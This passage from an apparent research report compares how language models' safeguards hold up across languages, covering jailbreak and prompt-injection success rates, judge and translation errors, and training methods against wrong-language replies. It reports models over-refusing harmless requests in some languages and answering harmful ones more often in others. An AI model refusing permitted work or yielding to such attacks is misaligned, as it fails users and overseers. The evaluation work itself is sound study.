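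Attack success against the small Apertus model fell from the first version to version 1.5 in every language in the table, and in Chinese it fell from 15.0% to 1.3%. The preference data for version 1.5 were almost all in English, so this looks like cross-lingual transfer. In Amharic it barely fell, as one would expect if transfer depends on how well the model knows the language. But the developers changed many other things between the versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

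The two models whose refusal rates vary least across languages are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has published the safety data used to train them. Refusals learned in English may have carried over, or the developers may have trained on refusals in dozens of languages.

Safety scores also varied more between models than between languages in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026). It gave 14 models 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores of 1.00 in English and overall, while Mistral Large scored 0.20 in English and 0.17 overall. The other 12 models scored on average only 0.03 lower overall than in English.

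That comparison understates the gap, because a quarter of the full set is in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three languages. The prompts may have been too easy to reveal any gap in the two models with perfect scores.

Newer models can still refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models in seven languages on tasks where they could call a tool. Gemma-4-31B answered 1.7% to 24.5% of harmful requests directly, without calling a tool, depending on the language, and the rate was highest in Igbo. Qwen-3.5-27B never did so in any of the seven languages, but it did produce harmful output after calling a tool, so a model that never answers harmful requests directly can still be unsafe as an agent.

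Poor comprehension can't easily explain every gap. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, the success rate was 15 percentage points higher in Pidgin than in English. This is more surprising, because Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English and large models should understand much of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well in Pidgin as in English and slightly better in Yoruba.

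### Developers' own figures and over-refusal

Developers test refusal in several languages before release, but a result pooled across languages can hide a weak result in one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of single harmful requests through the programming interface with no added instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai.

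The card gives one average, 94.67%, for all seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, the model could have scored about 95% in every language, or 97% in six and 81% in the seventh. None of the seven is a low-resource language by web share, so the result provides little evidence about how the model would perform in Yoruba or Igbo.

The website's instructions cut harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, which is a large gap by the standards of the language tests. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures were replies that declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. Results from a model tested without such instructions may therefore overstate the harm that users of a finished product would encounter, whatever the language.

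On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the same model refused 0% through the programming interface and 0.34% on the website, again averaged over the seven languages. Smaller open models do much worse. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), one model's over-refusal rate was 6.4% in English and between 13% and 23.7% in other languages. Such a model may also answer harmful requests more often in those languages.

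### Why the rates differ so widely

The choice of requests can reverse the result. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used direct requests and WildJailbreak, a set of long prompts that hide a harmful request in role-play or a similar framing. Replies to direct requests became more harmful in most comparisons outside English. But on WildJailbreak, refusals rose in several languages, including by 27.8 percentage points in Bengali for Llama-3.1-8B and by 41.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

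The likely reason is that these small models follow a complicated framing less well in Bengali. Even the WildJailbreak replies that weren't refusals were less harmful outside English, with average scores of 51 against 73 in English for Llama, and 55 against 73 for Qwen. Some of this drop may come from the limit of 768 tokens per reply, which cut off more in languages that need more tokens for the same text.

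Translated requests may also differ from what speakers of a language would ask. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides about 500 scenarios for each of ten African language groups, with ratings of how plausible and authentic they are. In nine of the groups, about 99% or more of the scenarios were rated good on both. The figure for Wolof was about 85%, so a result for Wolof would be based on weaker scenarios than one for Hausa.

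According to *PowerBench* (2026), Marx and Dunaiski compared single requests with conversations of several turns, and only in the longer conversations did the choice of language make a significant difference to how harmful the replies were. Gaikwad cites another study that found up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English requests. That comparison changes both language and length, so it can't show how much each contributed.

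Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested three models in six languages and scored refusals and harmful answers separately. In English, the models refused 39.3% of the harmful requests on average and gave harmful answers to 4.7%. The replies to the other 56% were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Counting every reply other than a refusal as a failure would give a failure rate of 61%, while counting only harmful answers would give 4.7%.

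A joint exercise by government bodies measured whether each reply was acceptable as well as whether it was a refusal. It tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on five categories of harm in ten languages, and people checked the judge model's labels (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise, which translated more than 6,000 prompts.

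The number of attempts matters a great deal as well. If a request has a probability $p$ of getting through in any one language, and the languages are independent, the probability that it gets through in at least one of $k$ languages is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.10$ and $k = 5$, this is 41%. A model that fails on one request in ten in each language can therefore have a combined rate about four times as high, without being any less safe in a single conversation.

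Gaikwad contrasts Llama 3.1's 9.3% with GPT-4's 79% and sees the difference as consistent with two more years of safety training. But the 79% is a combined rate, which counts a request if the model failed on it in any of several languages, while the 9.3% is an average over languages. Llama's combined rate would be between 13% (if failures in different languages overlapped as much as possible) and 47% (if they never overlapped). GPT-4's average is 35%. Llama still does better, but the two tests used different requests, mostly different languages and different judges, so the comparison can't show how much safety training has improved.

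### Leaving out the requests that failed in English

Some studies count all unsafe replies in a language. Others, including Migone's, leave out requests that had already drawn an unsafe reply in English, so that the score reflects what translation changed. Let $N$ be the set of requests, $U_E$ those with an unsafe reply in English, and $U_L$ those with an unsafe reply in language $L$. The bypass rate is then

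$$B_L = \frac{|U_L \setminus U_E|}{|N \setminus U_E|}.$$

Suppose two models each receive the same 100 requests in English and in Hausa. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 40 | 5 |
| Safe in English | 60 | 95 |
| Unsafe in both languages | 34 | 4 |
| Safe in English, unsafe in Hausa | 18 | 23 |
| All unsafe replies in Hausa | 52 | 27 |
| Rise from English to Hausa | 12 points | 22 points |
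| Bypass rate | 18/60 = 30% | 23/95 = 24% |

Which model ranks worse depends on the measure, even though all the measures are based on the same replies. Model A is worse for a Hausa speaker, since it gives unsafe replies to 52% of the requests. Model B has the larger gap between languages, 22 points against 12. Translation also turned 23 of Model B's safe replies into unsafe ones, against 18 of Model A's. But Model A has the higher bypass rate, because its 18 bypasses are out of only 60 requests.

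Migone found something similar with real models. Nine of the ten changed rank across three ways of conditioning on English results, although all three were meant to estimate the same quantity. A ranking based on one of these scores is therefore not reliable, but the finding that every model had a substantial bypass rate does not depend on the ranking.

The bypass rate can also overstate the effect of changing the language, because many models vary their answers when given the same request twice. If a model gave an unsafe reply to any request 10% of the time, at random and in every language, its bypass rate would be 10% even though language made no difference. Repeating the requests in English would reveal this, because the second round would also have a "bypass rate" of 10%. Subtracting that baseline from the Hausa rate gives a better estimate of the effect of changing the language.

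## Sources of error in the refusal tests

A model may appear to give more unsafe replies in Swahili than in English because its safeguards are weaker in Swahili, because it misread the requests, because the translator changed them, or because the judge model mislabelled the replies. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure these causes separately. They gave the 315 requests in MultiJail, in ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. This made 61 configurations, and they collected ten replies to each request from each one. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million replies.

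### Item response theory

The method comes from educational testing. A pupil who scores 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 70% on an easy exam, so examiners estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole pattern of answers. Here the language models are the pupils, the requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a right answer. The probability of a safe reply is

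$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and more when ability is greater.

| Term | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general tendency to reply safely | Model |
| δ | How much that tendency changes in this language | Model and language |
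| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | Extra difficulty shared by all requests in this language | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

In an invented example, a request has α = 2 and difficulty β = 0.2, and a model has ability θ = 1.2. In English, the probability of a safe reply is σ(2 × (1.2 − 0.2)) = σ(2), or 88%. In Swahili, δ = −0.1, γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.6, so ability falls to 1.1 and difficulty rises to 0.9. The probability is then σ(2 × 0.2) = σ(0.4), or 60%. If τ were zero, it would be σ(1.6), or 83%. About 5 of the 28 percentage points lost therefore come from general differences between the languages. The other 23 come from something about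 this request in Swahili, such as a bad translation.

Using a single θ for each model makes sense only if models that refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse the others. This was largely true in MultiJail, where the strongest common factor in the replies was more than seven times as large as the next.

The split between γ and τ is harder to justify. Adding 0.3 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.3 from every Swahili τ would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the replies alone can't determine both. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. When they tested this procedure on simulated data in which half the requests had language gaps, all in the same direction, 60% of the chosen 40 had gaps, which is worse than picking at random. When the simulated gaps were distributed like those in the real data, between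 2.5% and 27% of the chosen requests had gaps. The estimates of τ also depend on the reference language, and only about 55 of the 100 largest gaps remain in the top 100 when a different one is used.

The fitted model describes the data well. Given one safe and one unsafe reply that were left out of the fitting, it rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 94% of the time, or 89% without τ. When all of a developer's models were left out, the figure fell to 83%, slightly below the 86% for a plain table of average rates for each request and language. The method is therefore more useful for explaining these 16 models than for predicting how others will behave.

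### Models that fail most often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe replies most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The choice of reference language barely affects this result, since the count stayed between 19 and 22 when Zhang and colleagues tried the other nine. But four settings of one model are not independent evidence, and when results are counted by model, the pattern appears in 6 of 16.

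Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was largest in its configurations without step-by-step reasoning, at 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its language ranking is based on far fewer unsafe replies. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is the more familiar pattern.

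The reversal applies to the totals, and individual requests could still be harder to handle safely outside English. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, and 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English, the same number as on MultiJail. This time the 22 included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The reversal is therefore not limited to Grok or MultiJail, but whether a developer's models show it depends partly on which requests are used.

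One possible explanation is that requests first written in English work best in English. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because XSafety was made differently, with Google Translate instead of human translators. But *All Languages Matter*, which introduced XSafety, reports that professional translators did the work and adapted the wording to each language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes machine translation followed by two rounds of professional proofreading. A better argument against the explanation is that much of XSafety seems to have been written first in Chinese, since its makers had to remove sentences tied to Chinese culture, so English wording would have had less of an advantage.

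Over-refusal in other languages could also produce a reversal, and MultiJail has no matching set of harmless requests that would reveal the over-refusal. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. The scoring counts a refusal of that request as safe.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured both vulnerability to harmful prompts and overcaution with harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a vulnerability score (lower is safer) of 14.0 in English, 7.0 in Arabic and 5.9 in Thai, but in Arabic and Thai it also wrongly treated many harmless prompts as harmful. The same overcaution may explain some of Grok's apparent safety in Bengali.

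### Misunderstood requests

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether poor comprehension made Grok look safer outside English. They used GPT-4.1 mini to identify replies that showed Grok had not understood the language, and it found them in 4.0% of Javanese replies, 1.8% of Swahili ones and 0.7% of Bengali ones, or 2.2% across the three languages. Excluding these replies raised Grok's unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still about six points below its rate in English.

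The audit rules out obvious failures to understand the prompt, but not subtler misreadings. Any reply that engaged with the content counted as genuine under its instructions, so a model that missed the criminal sense of a slang term and answered an innocent question would have passed. The audit's result is also for recent commercial models, whereas two thirds of GPT-4's Hmong replies were unclear in the 2023 test by Yong and colleagues.

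Mistral Large and Gemma 2 also often failed to understand the questions in a joint test by the international network of AI safety institutes. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, many Telugu replies counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological father, one model wrote a barely readable passage about a film star and then switched to English to discuss Reese Witherspoon.

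### Mistranslated requests

Zhang and colleagues compared four automatic measures of translation quality with τ, the gap specific to each request and language. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps. The correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

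That average hides some large errors. Human translators produced the set, but the native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and the models gave safe replies to that version only 43% of the time. A Chinese translation turned a question about drugging someone's drink into one about secretly drinking it. The 40 worst translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones.

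The hot-wiring request accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study. Bad translation may not fully explain this, because the gap was nearly as large in Thai, and none of the six severe mistranslations that Zhang and colleagues identified was in Thai. The request also affects their conclusion that gaps are larger for physical crimes such as theft than for abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average τ is 4.0 for theft and 2.2 for discrimination. Without the hot-wiring request, the theft average falls to about 2.1, though the average for weapons, 2.7, is still somewhat higher than for discrimination.

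The 1% figure also understates how much translation can affect a test, because it covers only τ. If a translator had weakened nearly every Javanese request, much of the effect would appear in γ instead. The automatic measures are also rough. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and only 0.09 in Chinese.

Machine-translated tests are likely to have more errors than MultiJail. Ning and colleagues found errors in 71% of a language model's unrevised Bengali translations and 36% of its unrevised Malay translations. After their full revision process, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. Many of these errors may not affect whether a model refuses. When Gaikwad dropped the requests on which two translation programs disagreed strongly, the unsafe rate changed by no more than 2.4 points in any language.

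A translation can look correct and still soften a request. In the institutes' joint test, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used *menyalin*, "to copy". A model that answers the Malay prompt and refuses the English one may be responding correctly to both.

### Errors by the judge

The joint test provides the best evidence on judge models. Its judge disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. The amount of text available in each language doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Malay or Swahili.

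The Japanese results show what kind of mistakes the judge made. The table covers 400 replies from each of the two anonymized models.

| Number of Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable, according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals, according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The human annotators agreed with the judge on every reply it labeled unacceptable, so its only errors about harm were harmful replies that it missed. For Model 2, the judge caught only 11 of the 30 harmful replies, but it still agreed with the annotators on acceptability in 95% of cases because most replies were safe.

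Disagreement most often arose when a reply opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. The judge often counted these replies as refusals, in English as well as in other languages. It also missed indirect refusals and any that did not come at the beginning, as in the many Farsi replies that explained the problem before declining.

If the judge misses some harmful answers, a test that counts them will make the model look safer in a given language than it is. If the judge misses polite refusals, a test that treats everything except a refusal as a failure will make the model look more dangerous in that language than it is.

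The human labels have weaknesses too. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In several languages one person did all the labelling, and four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another.

Using those human labels, the institutes found that both models were slightly less safe outside English, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. More than 80% of the differences in verdict between English and another language came from differences in the replies, not from differences in how strict the annotators were. The gap was widest for prompt injection, in which text in the prompt is meant to override the model's instructions. Korean reviewers found 98 cases where an attack worked only in Korean and 29 where it worked only in English. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best other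 language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The network later ran a similar test on agents that use tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two judge models disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages. The agents were only marginally safer in English overall, and in some categories they did worse in English than in other languages.

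GPT-5.2, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used, did better. On 300 replies, its safe or unsafe labels matched one human rater's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time. However, both raters were authors of the study, and they relied on Google Translate for languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.96 in English and about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese, based on only 30 replies in each language.

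Changing the judge also changed the scores. The unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for one GPT-4o mini configuration and from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok configuration when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge. A difference of three or four points between two studies may therefore be due entirely to their using different judges.

### One reply per request

Most refusal tests collect one reply to each request, but a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a model answers a request unsafely 10% of the time, a test that collects one reply will miss the problem 90% of the time, and a test that collects ten will still miss it 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

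This noise matters most when a test is small or when the question is about individual requests, and it largely averages out over a few hundred requests. With 315 requests and an unsafe rate of 10%, the standard error from random variation in the replies is at most 1.7 percentage points. With Faruna's 14 requests per language, it could be as much as 8 points. Zhang and colleagues found that replies varied more in low-resource languages, so one reply per request is least reliable in the languages where researchers most often report a gap.

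### Requests adapted to a local setting

Translating a request leaves its American names, agencies and places unchanged. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) varied language and setting separately. Their 1,235 tasks concern terrorism, weapons, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 670 depend on a particular country and come in four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or a South Korean setting. Native speakers translated the tasks and replaced, for example, an American military site with a comparable Korean one.

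The researchers expected the Korean setting to get past safeguards built around Western examples, but it lowered the average harm score for 14 models by about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Switching from English to Korean lowered the average by about 10 points. The tasks without a local setting scored lower in Korean than in English for 12 of the 14 models.

Much of the difference in compliance between English and Korean seems to come from how the prompts were made. Experts had refined them against American models until their role-play and disguises worked, and those tricks may work less well in translation. When Lee and colleagues reduced each task to a plain request of one or two sentences, the average difference between the languages almost disappeared. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but five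 open models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points, so the two groups largely offset each other in the average.

DeepSeek V3.2 was one of those five open models. But the DeepSeek model that Zhang and colleagues tested, also with mostly plain requests, failed most often in English. The two studies used different requests, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The lower harm in Korean is also not purely a gain in safety, because some models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean.

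Choosing a judge was difficult here too. The three-model panel that agreed best with people on the original English prompts scored 0.88 on them (where 1 is perfect) but 0.75 on the fully Korean versions. Lee and colleagues instead chose a panel of one Korean, one American and one Chinese model, which agreed with people more consistently across all four versions.

They also cite another Korean test set, CAGE, in which attacks succeeded more often with prompts adapted to Korea than with directly translated ones. CAGE used prompts written by a language model and covered a broader range of harms. The effect of local adaptation therefore varies between test sets.

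LinguaSafe, a dataset by Ning and colleagues, has 45,000 prompts in 12 languages. Some come from material written by native speakers, mostly on online forums and social media, and the rest were translated or locally adapted. English had the best score for only four of the nine models tested. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 28.2 in Korean and 30.5 in Hungarian, while Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better in Korean than in English. But the main results don't separate native prompts from translated ones, and the prompts differ between languages, so the results can't show how much the origin of a prompt matters.

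Translated and locally written tests measure different things. Comparing refusal rates across languages requires the same request in each, which translation provides. But as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out, translated tests use the list of harms from the English original. They can miss a fraud that works only through a Kenyan payment service, or include harms that don't exist locally. In the joint test, a request to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

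### Which findings hold up

The large gaps in particular models are hard to attribute to errors in the tests. People, not a judge model, labelled the replies that showed GPT-4's gap between Zulu and English in 2023, and GPT models still did worst in Swahili or Javanese when Zhang and colleagues collected ten replies to each request. Gaps of a few points could be due to such errors unless the researchers have checked both the translations and the judge in the languages concerned. The rises of 20 points or more in the 79-language study are larger than the shifts from changing the judge, but machine translation into 78 low-resource languages could account for an unknown part of them.

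Some models are safest in English, some vary little between languages, and others fail most often in English, so safeguards do not always weaken when a conversation leaves English.

Neither of the two hypotheses about transfer predicts that a model will be least safe in English, because refusals learned mostly from English should be at least as reliable in English as in any other language. However, English examples also teach a model to be helpful. If a developer trains heavily for helpfulness and lightly for refusal, the tendency to help may also be strongest in English, and the model may answer harmful requests in English that it would decline in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers' different aims for helpfulness and safety may play a part, but tests of finished models can't confirm this explanation.

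## Training experiments on reply language

Researchers can test what causes wrong-language replies by training copies of one model on different languages and counting the errors. Marchisio and colleagues had already found a clue in released models by running their benchmark on four of them before and after alignment training. The table shows line-level pass rates in percent, averaged over six prompt languages (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese).

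| Model | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

In these six languages, Meta's alignment training nearly eliminated the habit of replying in the user's language, while Cohere's strengthened it. Llama did worst in these languages. Over all 15 languages in the benchmark, Llama 2's score fell less, from 97.5% to 48.3%, because it still used the right language for most prompts in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

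Marchisio and colleagues attribute Llama's fall to English-centric alignment data, though the two companies' models differed in much more than the language of that data. The scores before alignment training are also hard to interpret, because a base model only continues text and may not answer the question. Command R's base version often translated a prompt instead of answering it, so some of its later improvement may come from learning to answer questions.

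### One base model, two training mixes

To isolate the effect of language, Marchisio and colleagues trained two versions of Command R Base. They trained the first with SFT on public English data, then preference tuning on English pairs. For the second, they added multilingual examples, mostly machine-translated, which made up 10% of the SFT data and 50% of the preference data. The table gives pass rates (%) on the benchmark's same-language and cross-language prompts.

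| Version | Same-language, lines | Same-language, words | Cross-language, lines | Cross-language, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R Base | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| After English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| After English preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| After multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| After multilingual preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 86.9 |

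The two SFT versions differ by 20.5 points on same-language prompts, although they started from the same model and even the multilingual mix was 90% English. The multilingual version was trained on somewhat more data in total, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, since extra English examples are equally consistent with "answer in English" and "answer in the language of the question".

The average pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%, but the change varied widely by language. Across Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Turkish, English SFT cut the average from 92% to 63%, with Arabic falling from 94.9% to 54.1%. But the rate rose from 74.0% to 96.0% in Italian and from 68.1% to 82.0% in Chinese. English SFT plausibly had two effects: it taught the model to answer prompts instead of translating them, and it made English more likely. In Italian, the first effect may have outweighed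 the second. After multilingual SFT, the pass rate was at least 96% in every language except Indonesian (90.0%).

On cross-language prompts, which include an instruction such as "Respond in French", English SFT raised Command R Base's pass rate from 1.1% to 78.3%. Multilingual SFT did no better. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that learning to follow English instructions is what matters here, because the prompts are in English.

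After English preference tuning, the model passed on 86.4% of the English prompts that asked for Arabic, but on only 54.4% of the prompts written in Arabic. It could still write Arabic, but it had become less likely to do so without being told.

Preference tuning also put more stray English words into replies. The same-language word score fell from 96.2% to 90.9% in the English version and from 95.5% to 93.4% in the multilingual one, even though half of the multilingual preference data was not in English. On cross-language prompts, the word score for Japanese ended at about 71% in both versions. Marchisio and colleagues point to reports that DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected reply, which would make rare tokens relatively more likely. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the result well, because English was the most common language in the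 training data.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Respond in My Language* that English instruction tuning raises the probability that a model gives to English replies, even when the prompt is in another language. This would be expected if training simply makes English more probable everywhere. A model can still know Arabic but start its answer to an Arabic prompt in English, because English has become the more likely opening.

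### A small multilingual share

Fewer than ten percent of the training examples may need to be in languages other than English. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on 4,640 examples. When they replaced 40 of the English examples with translations into 11 other languages, the model followed instructions better in those languages.

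A repeat of the experiment used only five languages besides English: Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. Scores also rose in Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi and Spanish, which had no examples in the fine-tuning data. In a further test with the total number of examples held fixed, the benefit to languages without examples levelled off at three or four training languages. A judge model produced these scores by comparing the quality of two replies, so they measure general helpfulness as well as the choice of language.

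*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) tested four models pretrained mostly on English. Fine-tuning on two or three languages was both necessary and sufficient for effective transfer on open-ended tasks where the model should reply in the language of the prompt. The improvements were in high- and medium-resource languages, so they may not extend to languages that barely appear in the model's pretraining data.

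Models given alignment training in only a few languages seem to learn to answer in the language of the question, even though their training examples would also fit narrower rules. They apply this rule to languages they saw only in pretraining.

The question and answer in each training example also need to be in the same language. *CC-Tuning* (2025) compared several methods of multilingual fine-tuning. One of them, SDRRL, transfers knowledge from well-resourced languages to others and often pairs a prompt in one language with an answer in another. Models trained with SDRRL frequently switched away from the prompt's language, while the other methods caused no significant language confusion. Adding languages to the data can therefore make this switching worse if the examples teach it.

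### Preference pairs that penalise the wrong language

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows a model only good answers, so it never directly penalises an answer in the wrong language. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suspected that this missing penalty caused language confusion. They first tracked the loss on purely Korean replies and on mixed-language replies during the pretraining of the SmolLM2 and OLMo2 model families. Both losses fell steadily, so the models were learning to predict mixed-language text as well as purely Korean text.

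They then fine-tuned the released assistants SmolLM2 1.7B and OLMo2 7B on about 10,000 Korean prompts. Each prompt came with a Korean reply to prefer and an English reply to reject. The training method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) - \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)},$$

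where $P(y)$ is the model's probability for the reply, averaged over its tokens, and $\beta$ (here 0.1) sets the weight of the penalty. The loss falls when the Korean reply becomes more probable, and falls further when the English one becomes less so.

The table gives the percentage of replies in which more than 90% of the sentences were almost entirely Korean, at a lower and a higher temperature.

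| Model and temperature | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 0.7 | 92.6 | 99.8 | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| SmolLM2, 1.2 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 90.5 | 99.9 |
| OLMo2, 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
| OLMo2, 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that penalising the unwanted language was unnecessary, although they conclude that it is effective. Plain SFT on Korean answers did as well as ORPO, which applies the penalty, and the largest difference between them in the table is 0.2 points. ORPO widened the gap in loss between Korean and mixed replies more than the other methods did, but this had almost no effect on what the models wrote.

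DPO, which also penalises the English reply, did much worse than plain SFT. One possible reason is that DPO rewards only the difference in probability between the Korean and English replies, so a model can increase that difference by making the English reply less probable without making good Korean more probable. SFT and ORPO train directly on the Korean answer. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why DPO did worse.

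The models showed no significant loss on a Korean multiple-choice test of general knowledge, history and vocabulary. The evaluation left out harder reasoning tests because the models were small, so it would have missed any damage to reasoning.

### Correcting one token at a time

A reply with one stray word may be good in every other respect. If training rejects the whole reply, it also makes the good parts less probable. *TLPO* (token-level policy optimisation) tries to avoid this by changing the model only at the point where the language went wrong. The method works as follows:

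1. The model answers a prompt, and a program finds the first token in the wrong language. Replies without an error play no part in the training.
2. The program lists the 16 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point.
3. The model continues each candidate for three more tokens, because a single character can take several tokens, and the program checks whether the result is in the right language.
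4. Training raises the probability of the good candidates and lowers that of the bad ones, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

The size of each push depends on how probable the token already was. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $R_i$, the push is

$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i - \mu)}{\sum_j |p_j\,(R_j - \mu)|}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_j p_j R_j}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

Suppose there are only three candidates for the next token in a Korean reply: two Korean tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a Ukrainian one with 0.3. The Korean tokens get a reward of 1 and the Ukrainian one gets 0, so $\mu$ is 0.7. The pushes are then about +0.36, +0.14 and −0.50. The likelier Korean token gets a larger push than the other, which helps keep it the likelier of the two.

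*TLPO* compares this method with SFT, DPO and ORPO on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained separately for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The pass rate is the percentage of replies with no words in the wrong language. English words count as errors only in the second pair of columns. Accuracy is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, some in English and some in the target language.

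| Method | Pass rate, English allowed | Accuracy | Pass rate, English penalised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| SFT | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
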